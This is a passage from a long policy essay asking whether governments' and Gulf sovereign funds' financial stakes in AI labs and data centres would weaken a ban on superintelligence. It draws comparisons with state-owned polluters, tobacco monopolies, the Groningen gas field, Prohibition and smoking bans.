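Evasion would matter more than it did in 2021, because a single hidden project could defeat a ban on superintelligence, while illegal tutoring and hidden Bitcoin mines do limited harm. Frontier training should be easier to detect than Bitcoin mining, because it normally takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, whereas miners can spread their machines over many small sites. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips were, and MIRI's draft treaty would require China to let foreign monitors track the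 output of chip plants that the Big Fund has spent years building up.

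## Gulf and other sovereign wealth funds

The American and Chinese governments mostly hold shares in companies they also regulate, whereas the Gulf monarchies have put much of their AI money into American frontier labs, which are subject to American law. Gulf rulers would have no vote in Congress on a ban, but a ban could cost them billions of dollars. Some of them are also building data centres where foreign labs could continue research banned in their own countries.

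A sovereign wealth fund invests a government's surplus, which often comes from oil or minerals. The magazine Prospect traces the idea to Texas, which set up a fund for its schools in the mid-19th century. Kuwait started one with oil money in the 1950s. Such a fund typically buys shares abroad so that the country still has an income when the oil runs out. The shares entitle the government to part of the companies' profits but give it no power over the laws those companies obey.

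Abu Dhabi's shares in AI companies create a conflict of interest for its own rulers when they decide whether to sign a treaty banning superintelligence and how strictly to enforce it at home. The shares do not give American legislators anything to lose if Congress passes a ban.

### Shares in American labs

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), began planning a dedicated AI investor in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That investor, MGX, is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, who also backed the Trump family's cryptocurrency company (Quartz, 2026).

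MGX has invested in three rival labs. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX co-led funding rounds of $122 billion at OpenAI and $30 billion at Anthropic. It also joined a $65 billion round at Anthropic and a $20 billion round at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. These totals include every investor's money, so MGX's own contributions were smaller. Holding stakes in all three labs protects MGX if one overtakes the others, but not if a ban affects them all.

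Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave some idea of how much MGX could lose. At the end of the first day's trading, MGX told reporters that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's value at just under $1.8 trillion, compared with $380 billion and $965 billion in the two earlier rounds. If MGX bought its shares at an average valuation of $600 billion, they would have roughly tripled, from $10 billion to $30 billion, and MGX would own about 1.7% of Anthropic.

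The US government's whole Intel stake was worth about $24 billion that month, and the American economy is about fifty times the size of the UAE's. A loss that would barely affect the US could therefore matter a good deal to the UAE. But MGX has also invested in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. A narrow ban might leave both mostly unaffected.

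Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, was the only known Middle Eastern investor in Anthropic before MGX's first announced investment, according to EnterpriseAM. The Qatari fund joined a $13 billion Anthropic funding round in 2025, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it invested again in 2026. Fortune (2026) lists it among xAI's investors in December 2024, along with Oman's state fund.

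These shares give their holders little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. An investor with 1.7% of the company would have roughly 1% of the votes.

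### Amodei's memo

An investor without votes can still influence a company that hopes to raise more money later. Amodei described this risk in a message to employees that leaked in July 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He accepted that the deals would enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it".

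Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that Amodei wanted the investors' role to be "purely financial". But he acknowledged that the promise of future funding rounds could give them "soft power" over the company. He still objected to putting AI hardware in the hands of Gulf governments.

The memo is good evidence that a lab's chief executive took the danger seriously, because he was justifying the investment to his staff and had no reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. It does not show that any Gulf government later used this influence. By September 2026 both Qatar and Abu Dhabi owned shares in Anthropic, and Amodei still called publicly for slower development, which could delay their returns. He opposes a ban, but he might well do so even without Gulf investors.

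Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The omission is awkward for Anthropic, but nothing suggests that Abu Dhabi requested it.

Anthropic can now also raise money on the stock market, so the prospect of another Gulf funding round probably gives Gulf investors less influence over the company than it did in 2025. To affect an American ban, these investors would have to change what a lab tells Congress, and the lab would then have to persuade enough members to change their votes.

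### Norway and Singapore

Norway's fund is much larger than MGX and much less dependent on AI. According to Prospect, it has well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian citizen, invested in thousands of companies. If 15% of the fund were in companies whose value a ban would halve, it would lose about $150 billion. That is more than MGX's target for its entire portfolio, but only 7.5% of Norway's fund. A fund with 80% of its money in such companies would lose 40%.

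Singapore is a less clear contrast. Its two state investors, GIC and Temasek, spread their money over many industries, but they have also invested heavily in particular labs. GIC was one of six co-leaders of Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to its announcement (GIC, 2026), and Temasek was another significant investor. CNA describes GIC as one of Anthropic's largest investors, and EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that GIC will keep its shares now that it could sell them on the open market. A Singaporean minister could therefore have a financial reason to dislike a ban, though the country's other investments would soften the loss.

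### AI as a replacement for oil

The Gulf states also want to build AI industries at home. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, which Tahnoon controls, is leading the work. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Its first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

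Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reports that the state oil company, Aramco, has bought nearly half of it. The fund keeps the other 51%. Saudi oil profits are therefore directly funding an industry meant to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

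State money may not be enough to fund the Gulf's AI plans. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) describes how Humain is seeking outside capital and a stock market listing as the government reins in its spending. Humain has also begun to find foreign customers. In October 2026 it expanded its computing deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them intended for an unnamed American company, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). Qatar's national AI company, Qai, has a similar plan and has announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firm Brookfield, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026).

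A fund that loses money on Anthropic can invest what remains in something else. A government cannot easily pull out of a half-built data centre, or out of an economic plan that relies on AI for revenue as oil declines. Prospect, like other critics of sovereign wealth funds, cites Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But Norway is protecting the industry that supplies its fund's money, not the fund's foreign shares, so the example fits the Gulf's data centres better than its stakes in American labs.

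Like Europe's gigafactories, the data centres could still run existing models under a narrow ban. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. But the campus would lose any income from training new models, and perhaps some of the demand that better models would have created.

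### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 has already strained these plans. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing its supposed location.

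The UAE is now redesigning the project, according to six sources cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was a single campus of 10 square miles. Officials expect to continue the first phase with more protection from air attack, and to spread most of the rest around the country. They are considering underground buildings and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

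Saudi Arabia has also kept building. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain considered its construction programme on schedule and planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, twice the figure for 2030. Both governments evidently want an AI industry enough to keep building it within range of Iranian missiles, so a ban that only made the industry less profitable might not persuade them to stop.

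The new designs would also make a treaty harder to verify. Satellites can easily photograph a 10-square-mile campus, but inspectors would have more trouble monitoring computers inside a mountain.

### Could the Gulf states undermine a ban?

A Gulf government can't repeal an American law, but it could refuse to join an international ban, and the reward for refusing would grow as other countries joined. Suppose AI companies would pay $100 billion a year for somewhere to train banned models, and ten countries could host them. If all ten allowed it, each might earn $10 billion, but if nine joined the ban, the tenth could earn up to $100 billion. A superintelligent system that escaped control would also threaten the host country, so its rulers would allow the training only if they doubted the danger or thought the money was worth the risk.

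Stargate UAE could make such a holdout a serious problem. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site's first 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Europe's gigafactories, they would reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about five hours. A training run 1,000 times that limit would take about seven months.

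But the Gulf states do not make these chips and need American permission to buy them. The UAE obtained it by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes how Trump withdrew Biden's detailed rules on chip exports in May 2025 and took a more transactional approach. A US government that wanted to enforce a ban could stop the supply and order American companies to leave the campuses. It could also press Gulf rulers who rely on American forces for protection, which the war has made more valuable.

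Export controls would not stop chips already in the Gulf from working. A determined government could take over a data centre and run it for several years, though probably less well without American engineers and spare parts. It would also need researchers. If the ban covered Americans' work abroad, American executives and staff could not avoid it by moving a project to Abu Dhabi, so the government there would have to recruit people from countries outside the treaty.

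If only the United States banned superintelligence, the Gulf states could try to buy chips from China, but China is short of them too. If both countries signed a treaty banning it, there would be no large supplier left. Whether the Gulf states could hold out against a ban therefore depends heavily on Washington, which has financial and political reasons to keep exporting chips.

Gulf governments would probably find it safer to ask for exemptions than to defy both Washington and Beijing. They might want permission to finish the data centres they have started, or a higher computing limit for national projects such as ALLaM, Humain's Arabic language model. MGX and its partners have bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it, and Washington might grant exemptions to avoid discouraging such investment. Each exemption would give other countries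 a reason to demand the same, and enough exemptions could raise the treaty's limits until it no longer prevented superintelligence.

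## How governments regulate what they own or profit from

The critics' second premise is that a stake in an industry makes a government more lenient towards it. Few governments have held AI shares long enough to test this, but many have owned power stations, cigarette factories or gas fields for decades. Evidence from these industries mostly supports the premise when the state owns a business outright or depends on its income, but there is much less evidence about small shareholdings like the American stake in Intel.

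### Public and private polluters under American law

Governments own some American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which must obey the same environmental laws as privately owned ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often the two groups broke those laws and how often regulators punished them. The data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

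They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. A private company that breaks the law may lose investors as well as pay a fine. Regulators have less to gain from fining a public body, because the public pays the fine, and they can hardly threaten to close it. Public bodies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened a protected fish, Congress exempted the dam.

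Konisky and Teodoro used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant. They adjusted for a facility's size, its past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
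| Serious clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

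The differences look smaller in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by about one percentage point.

Only the difference in fines is clear evidence that regulators were lenient. Konisky and Teodoro argue that their data cover nearly every relevant facility, so even the differences that fail the usual statistical test are real. But this shows only that the differences existed in those years, and something other than ownership could have caused them.

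Governments may own the facilities that are hardest to keep clean, such as old water systems or hospitals in poor areas, which could explain their worse records. Testing and reporting violations are good evidence against this explanation, because a utility commits one by missing a water sample or publishing a report late, regardless of how dirty its river is. Public utilities did worst relative to private ones on these violations.

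Another possible explanation is that public bodies are short of money and staff. That could explain late reports, and it is partly what Konisky and Teodoro expected, since public managers find it harder to raise funds. It explains the lower fines less naturally, although a regulator might be lenient with a hospital that cannot pay.

We can learn little from the study about the effect of financial stakes, because the regulators usually had none. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the law. The federal Environmental Protection Agency earns nothing when a city saves money on its power plant. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were reluctant to punish other governments, but Intel is a company that can raise money from investors, and its other shareholders would bear about 90% of any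 fine.

### Chinese state-owned companies

Governments in China often collect the profits of the companies they regulate. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003), in *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, studied pollution charges on Chinese factories. Factories could bargain with local officials to pay less than the rules required, and state-owned factories bargained more successfully than private ones. But factories in financial trouble also did well, so officials may have granted some of the leniency to keep struggling employers in business.

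*Environmental Policy and Exports* (Hering and Poncet, 2014) examined a policy that set stricter limits on sulphur dioxide in selected Chinese cities. Exports from the most polluting industries fell in those cities relative to others, but state-owned companies were less affected than private ones. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of polluters because it shows how companies responded when the rules changed. State-owned companies may still have coped better for reasons other than lenient enforcement, such as easier access to bank loans.

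Political rank may matter more than profit. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) argues that the largest companies owned by the central government can resist environmental officials because they are well connected. The heads of some of these companies hold the rank of vice-minister, which puts them above most of the officials who might inspect them. China's largest telecoms companies, which now own shares in DeepSeek, have that kind of standing. A small state shareholding does not automatically give DeepSeek the same standing, and Intel has no equivalent.

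### Tobacco companies with state owners

Tobacco is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because effective regulation reduces sales of the product itself. *State-ownership of tobacco industry* (Hogg, Hill and Collin, 2016) reviews the research on state-owned tobacco companies, which account for over 40% of world production. Some researchers think a government that profits from smoking will always be reluctant to reduce it. Others think the outcome depends on which officials are in charge. A few hope that a state could order its own company to sell less, but this has hardly been tried.

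China's tobacco monopoly fits the first view, but Thailand is the main evidence against it. The Thai state also owns a tobacco company, yet Thailand became a world leader in tobacco control after it kept the company's managers out of health policy. A state can therefore profit from an industry and still regulate it strictly, at least if it does not try to abolish the industry.

Selling a state-owned company does not reliably lead to better regulation. Privatised tobacco companies have tended to advertise more, charge less and lobby harder against regulation. The Examination, a news organisation that covers global health, reports that smoking rose sharply in several former Soviet countries that privatised their monopolies without effective tobacco laws. A government that sold its AI shares would lose one reason to be lenient, but the new owners would still lobby it.

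It can also be hard to tell whether state ownership is what slows regulation. Ethiopia signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004 but took about a decade to ratify it, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* attributes the delay partly to the government's ownership of the only tobacco producer. But the United States also signed in 2004 and has never ratified the treaty, although its tobacco companies are private.

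Many governments own only part of a tobacco company, which is closer to the American position in Intel. At least 17 countries own some or all of a domestic tobacco company, according to The Examination's *The public-health dilemma of state-owned tobacco companies* (2025). Three minority holdings have had different results:

- **Japan.** The finance ministry holds about a third of Japan Tobacco and also supervises the industry. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, write that lobbying for tobacco there typically takes place between government officials. When Japan restricted indoor smoking in 2018, it exempted many small bars and restaurants.
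- **Bangladesh.** State bodies own roughly a tenth of British American Tobacco's local company, about the same proportion as the US government owns of Intel. Officials drafted rules to keep the industry out of health policy, but *’A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* describes how progress stalled. The government earns far more from tobacco taxes than from its dividends, so the shares may not be the main cause.
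- **India.** State-owned insurers made up six of the ten largest shareholders in ITC, the country's biggest cigarette maker. In 2016 India nevertheless required health warnings to cover 85% of each packet, among the largest in the world. ITC temporarily closed its cigarette factories in protest.

Japan's finance ministry has power over the tobacco industry as well as an interest in its profits, and senior Bangladeshi officials have sat on the board of the tobacco company their government partly owns. India's tobacco shares belong to insurers that have no say in health policy. Three countries are too few to prove it, but they suggest that a minority stake does more harm when the officials who manage it also influence the rules. The United States separates these roles less than India does, because the Commerce Department negotiated the government's stake in Intel and also runs export controls.

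### The Groningen gas field

The Dutch government's handling of the Groningen gas field is an unusually well-documented case of a state putting income before safety. The field, in the north of the Netherlands, is one of the largest in the world. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting the gas in 1963 in partnership with the state. Over the next 60 years the Dutch treasury earned €363 billion from the field and the two companies made €66 billion, according to Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023). The state received about 85% of the total.

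The Dutch Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen later collected more than 600,000 documents and questioned ministers and officials under oath. It found in its 2023 report, *Groningers before Gas*, that the partners' agreements stated only one aim, which was to get as much value as possible from the gas. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for the gas income, the energy supply and the safety of residents, and some of its civil servants also held positions in the partnership.

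Extracting gas causes the ground to settle, which can set off earthquakes. NAM denied this connection until 1993. For years afterwards, officials and companies believed that no earthquake in the area could exceed magnitude 3.9, although the scientific estimates behind that figure allowed for stronger ones.

In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck near the village of Huizinge. It was the strongest the field had produced, and it did more damage than a natural earthquake of that size because it was shallow and the local soil is soft. The mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines, concluded that stronger earthquakes were possible and could kill people. In January 2013 it advised the government to reduce extraction as far and as fast as realistically possible.

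Extraction rose instead. The minister of economic affairs, Henk Kamp, ordered more research. His officials knew the country could manage with 20 billion cubic metres less Groningen gas a year by adding nitrogen to gas from elsewhere, but they did not tell him. In the spring, GasTerra, the half state-owned company that sold the gas, warned the ministry that output would be high and that there was still time to limit it. Officials told the company to carry on. The field produced 54 billion cubic metres in 2013, well above the previous years, and GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, gave the company 10 out of 10 for its sales.

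The clearest evidence that money changed a decision comes from the following January, when Kamp proposed limiting production in 2014 to 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wrote to him that a gradual reduction would be "an enormous loss for the budget". The cabinet settled on 42.5 billion, against the regulator's advice.

The state had also protected the business from another regulator. In 2011 the Dutch competition authority fined GasTerra more than €400 million for abusing its market power. Kamp's predecessor, Maxime Verhagen, urged the authority's head to drop the fine, and the authority withdrew it in return for other measures. The committee called Verhagen's intervention improper.

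In 2015, the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters, had reached similar conclusions about the earthquakes. It found that residents' safety had no influence on decisions about gas extraction until 2013 (Resilience's *Quakes in Gas Fields Ignored for Years, Dutch Agency Finds*). The board described the companies and the ministry as a "closed system" (Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead*). It also criticised the mining regulator for lacking independence (DutchNews.nl's *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields*, 2015).

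### Was the money to blame?

Ministers said they had to keep supplying the gas because homes in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France depended on it. The concern was real, since ordinary boilers and cookers there could not burn most other gas without changes, but the committee called it a smokescreen. Each time the regulator advised a reduction, the government found it could make one without causing a serious shortage.

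The officials also made honest mistakes. Independent scientists, who did not profit from the gas, had underestimated the earthquakes too. Shell and ExxonMobil had their own reasons to lobby for high production and would have done so under any system of ownership.

Oklahoma had a similar problem with private oil and gas companies. They pumped wastewater underground, and earthquakes became far more common after 2009. The state's geological survey did not accept until 2015 that the wastewater was very likely causing most of them. Regulators can be slow to act even against an industry that the state does not own, although Oklahoma did collect taxes on its oil and gas.

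Former heads of the Dutch mining regulator told the committee that extraction at a smaller field would have stopped immediately after earthquakes as strong as Groningen's. The state normally had a large share in the smaller fields too, through the state-owned company EBN, so ownership alone does not explain why Groningen kept producing. The country depended on Groningen for income and heating in a way it did not depend on any small field.

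### How the field closed

Outsiders forced the first large reductions in gas extraction. Residents and local authorities challenged the government's plans before the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The Council set a lower limit in 2015, and in 2017 it ruled that the minister had not justified his new limit. Residents also persuaded a court to order an investigation into whether NAM had committed a crime, after which Shell and ExxonMobil wanted the state to take responsibility for how much gas NAM extracted.

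Another strong earthquake struck Zeerijp in January 2018. The new economic affairs minister, Eric Wiebes, decided to end gas extraction by 2030, and the government later brought the date forward. By then the state had much less to lose. Its total gas income had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy was growing. An official told the committee that Wiebes wanted a financial argument to win over his colleagues, who might accept an earlier closure if it reduced the cost of repairing and strengthening houses.

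This sequence complicates the critics' case. The government was unwilling to make deep cuts when the field was most profitable, but courts imposed cuts that made it less profitable and therefore easier to close. Progressively lower limits on AI training could reduce a government's stake in the same way, if someone outside the government could compel it to start imposing them.

The Dutch government then kept its promise even though gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, making the gas left in the ground far more valuable. In January 2023 Gasunie, the state-owned network operator, advised against closing the field permanently that October, Gas Outlook reports. The government ended regular production in October 2023 anyway, and a law made the closure permanent in April 2024. Residents' anger helps to explain why ministers held firm, because reopening the field would have meant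 breaking a promise to people whose houses were still cracked. A superintelligence ban that prevented a disaster would lack this kind of support, because there would be no victims to defend it.

The state and the companies had never agreed how their partnership would end. Shell and ExxonMobil claimed compensation for about 30 billion cubic metres of gas they could no longer extract, and the partners also argued over who should pay for the damage. In June 2026 a court ruled that, for the time being, NAM did not have to contribute to compensation for the lost value of unsold homes (NL Times' *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company in Groningen* (2026)). A government that banned superintelligence while holding shares in AI companies could face similar claims from the other owners.

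### From gas income to chip shares

The Dutch state's financial stake in Groningen was much larger than the American government's stake in Intel. Gas income in 2013 alone was about 2% of Dutch annual economic output, while all of the American government's Intel shares were worth less than 0.1% of US output in November 2026. Unlike a paper gain on Intel shares, the gas income was also cash that ministers had already planned to spend, so Dijsselbloem would have had to replace any that was lost.

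The tariff on Nvidia's chip exports is more like the gas income, but it has raised too little for the US Treasury to depend on it. A Gulf state that came to rely on income from its data centres would be much closer to the Netherlands' position.

The two dangers also differ in who would suffer. The ministers who spent the gas money were in The Hague, nearly 200 kilometres from the earthquakes, and the committee repeatedly heard that the government would have acted sooner if the houses had been in the more populous west. Uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten ministers too, so those who believe in the danger have a personal reason for caution that the Dutch ministers lacked.

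Groningen is most relevant to a government with a small stake in AI because it shows how doubt about a danger can be used to justify delay. In late 2012 the partners in the gas business favoured "buying time", and the minister could cite real scientific uncertainty when he asked for more studies, so nobody in the Dutch government had to argue that money mattered more than lives. The ministry's one official with geological training had argued that uncertainty was no reason to wait. Experts disagree far more about superintelligence than they did about the earthquakes, so a government that preferred not to ban it could keep commissioning research for years.

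## Governments that banned, or failed to ban, what paid them

A government can regulate an industry strictly and still collect money from it, as Thailand does with tobacco. A ban ends that income, or at least stops it growing, so bans are a harder test of the critics' third premise, that a stake can block a ban that would otherwise pass. Few governments have banned something that paid them, and those that did had usually found another source of income first or arranged to lose the money gradually.

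### American Prohibition

Before the First World War, the US federal government got most of its revenue from customs duties and alcohol taxes, with alcohol taxes alone supplying about a third. Campaigners had wanted to ban alcohol since the mid-19th century, but Congress did not propose a constitutional amendment to do so until December 1917. In *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), Boudreaux and Pritchard argued that Congress could not afford a ban until it had the income tax.

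Congress introduced the modern income tax in 1913 and raised it sharply to pay for World War I. Receipts rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918, when customs and alcohol together brought in only $624 million. Congress passed the largest increase in October 1917 and had forecast the yield fairly accurately, so when members voted for Prohibition two months later, they knew they could do without the alcohol money. The ban took effect in January 1920.

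The Depression then reduced the income tax revenue that had replaced alcohol taxes. Receipts fell by 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices. The Democrats' 1932 platform promised to legalise beer, partly to raise "a proper and needed revenue". The states ratified the repeal of Prohibition in December 1933, and alcohol taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue that year to 13% in 1936. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument.

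Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that public opinion had also moved towards repeal. Other scholars think money mattered less. Schrad (2007), in *Constitutional Blemishes*, emphasises the war, which let campaigners present sobriety as patriotic and as a way to save grain. The number of dry states rose from 10 to 32 between 1915 and 1918, and the House debated the amendment for less than six hours. Ten countries adopted prohibition in this period, so American tax law cannot be the whole explanation. But the war also brought the big increase in income tax, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Schrad grants that the government had a "vested fiscal interest" in legal alcohol before the war.

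Russia is the hardest case to explain by money alone. The Tsar's government banned vodka in 1914, although its own vodka monopoly supplied about a quarter of its revenue. A state can evidently ban a product that it sells and depends on for revenue, at least in an emergency. The Soviet government brought vodka back in 1925, largely for the money.

Organised business also mattered to Prohibition in the United States. Munger and Schaller (1997), in *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments*, compared how the states voted on the two amendments and concluded that citizens' preferences had not changed wholesale. Alcohol producers had failed to mobilise effectively in 1919, and the combination of moral and economic arguments that had won support for Prohibition no longer held together by 1933.

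Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017), in *The politics of beer*, studied an earlier step, the March 1933 votes to legalise weak beer. Party membership and local brewing interests helped explain how members of Congress voted, but how badly the Depression had hurt their states did not. This does little to refute Boudreaux and Pritchard, because federal revenue would help every state, and a comparison between states cannot detect a motive that all members shared.

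The beer vote also shows how a legislature can weaken a ban without repealing it. The Constitution prohibited "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them, and Congress originally set the limit at 0.5% alcohol by volume. In 1933 Congress passed a law that treated beer of about 4% as not intoxicating, eight days after President Roosevelt asked for it. A government that needed money could loosen a superintelligence ban in the same way, by raising the limit on training compute.

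### Two smoking bans

New Zealand and Britain have both passed laws against ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The oldest people affected turn 18 in January 2027. New Zealand repealed its law long before then, and Britain's is about to take effect.

New Zealand's 2022 law contained two other measures that would have reduced smoking sooner. It would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 in July 2024, and the nicotine in cigarettes by almost 95% from April 2025. According to interest.co.nz's *Treasury has tried to put a price on the Government's anti-smoking campaign*, officials predicted that annual tobacco revenue would fall from NZ$1.886 billion in 2022 to NZ$1.036 billion in 2027, but admitted they could not be sure.

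The National Party won the most seats in the October 2023 election after promising tax cuts. It had planned to pay for them partly with a tax on foreign house buyers, but had to drop that tax to form a coalition. Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, then said the smoking law had a significant effect on the government's books, "with about a billion dollars there". RNZ's *Smokefree law changes a 'completely backwards step'* (2023) treated this as an admission that the coalition had scrapped the law to fund tax cuts.

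Willis's words support a weaker claim. She also said that both of National's partners, ACT and New Zealand First, had insisted on repeal. National and ACT had voted against the law in 2022. The cabinet paper on repeal, in the Ministry of Health's *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act* (2024), gave other reasons, arguing that the law would burden shopkeepers, attract criminals to the few shops still selling tobacco and encourage a black market.

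According to the same paper to ministers, repeal might add NZ$1.5 billion to tax revenue over four years. That is only around 0.3% of the government's tax revenue, but it was useful to a party that had just lost the money for its main promise. The coalition moved quickly. Cabinet had waived the usual impact analysis for repeals in its first 100 days, and the *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Act 2024* received royal assent on 5 March 2024.

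Money explains the repeal of the limits on shops and nicotine better than it explains the repeal of the generational ban. The generational ban would have affected only 18- and 19-year-olds by the end of the four-year forecast in June 2028, so almost all of the NZ$1.5 billion must have come from the other limits. The coalition could have kept the generational ban at very little cost in those years, and its decision to repeal it anyway suggests that it disliked the policy itself.

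The law would also have benefited the public but cost the government money. A study described by PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, estimated that the whole package would raise citizens' incomes by a total of US$31 billion by 2050. The government would lose US$11.5 billion over the same period, because it would collect less tobacco tax and pay pensions for longer.

Britain adopted the generational ban without New Zealand's limits on nicotine and the number of shops, so its losses will build up slowly. Its roughly 6 million smokers each pay about £1,500 a year in tobacco duty. If a tenth of an age group of 800,000 people would have smoked, and they all obeyed the law, each new age group would cost the Treasury about £120 million a year. Cigarette duty already fell by more than that in a single year without a ban, from £7.6 billion in 2022/23 to £6.5 billion in 2023/24, according to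 HM Treasury's *Tobacco* (2025).

British politicians were also less divided. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, proposed the ban in October 2023. His bill ran out of time before the 2024 election, and the new Labour government introduced its own. That bill became law in 2026, and the ban applies from January 2027, according to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. Britain has therefore shown that a government can pass such a ban while collecting billions from tobacco. The law has not yet cost the government any money, so it is not yet clear whether a government will keep such a ban.

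### Danish oil

Denmark was the European Union's largest oil producer in December 2020, when its parliament cancelled the next round of North Sea oil and gas licences and all future rounds. It also set 2050 as the date for ending production. The state had a financial interest in the decision because it taxed the oil companies' profits and its own company, Nordsøfonden, held 20% of the licences.

The decision cost Denmark little. The energy ministry estimated the total at about 13 billion kroner ($2.1 billion) spread over decades, which is less than 1% of one year's economic output. Danish oil production had been falling since the mid-2000s, and the French company Total had pulled out of the licensing round two months before the decision, leaving only one applicant.

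Parliament let companies keep producing from their existing fields, so the state kept its income from that production. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government sought more gas from those fields but did not reopen the licensing rounds.

A narrow superintelligence ban would also spare existing business, and Denmark's case shows that a government can pass such a law even when it owns part of the industry. But the Danish government gave up the last years of a shrinking industry, while AI companies expect their best years to come later.

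### Data centres and the counties that tax them

American counties are an example much closer to AI. Many tax data centres' buildings and computers, yet some have stopped companies from building more data centres.

Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or almost $3,000 per resident. If the county lost this money, it would have to raise other taxes steeply or cut services such as schools.

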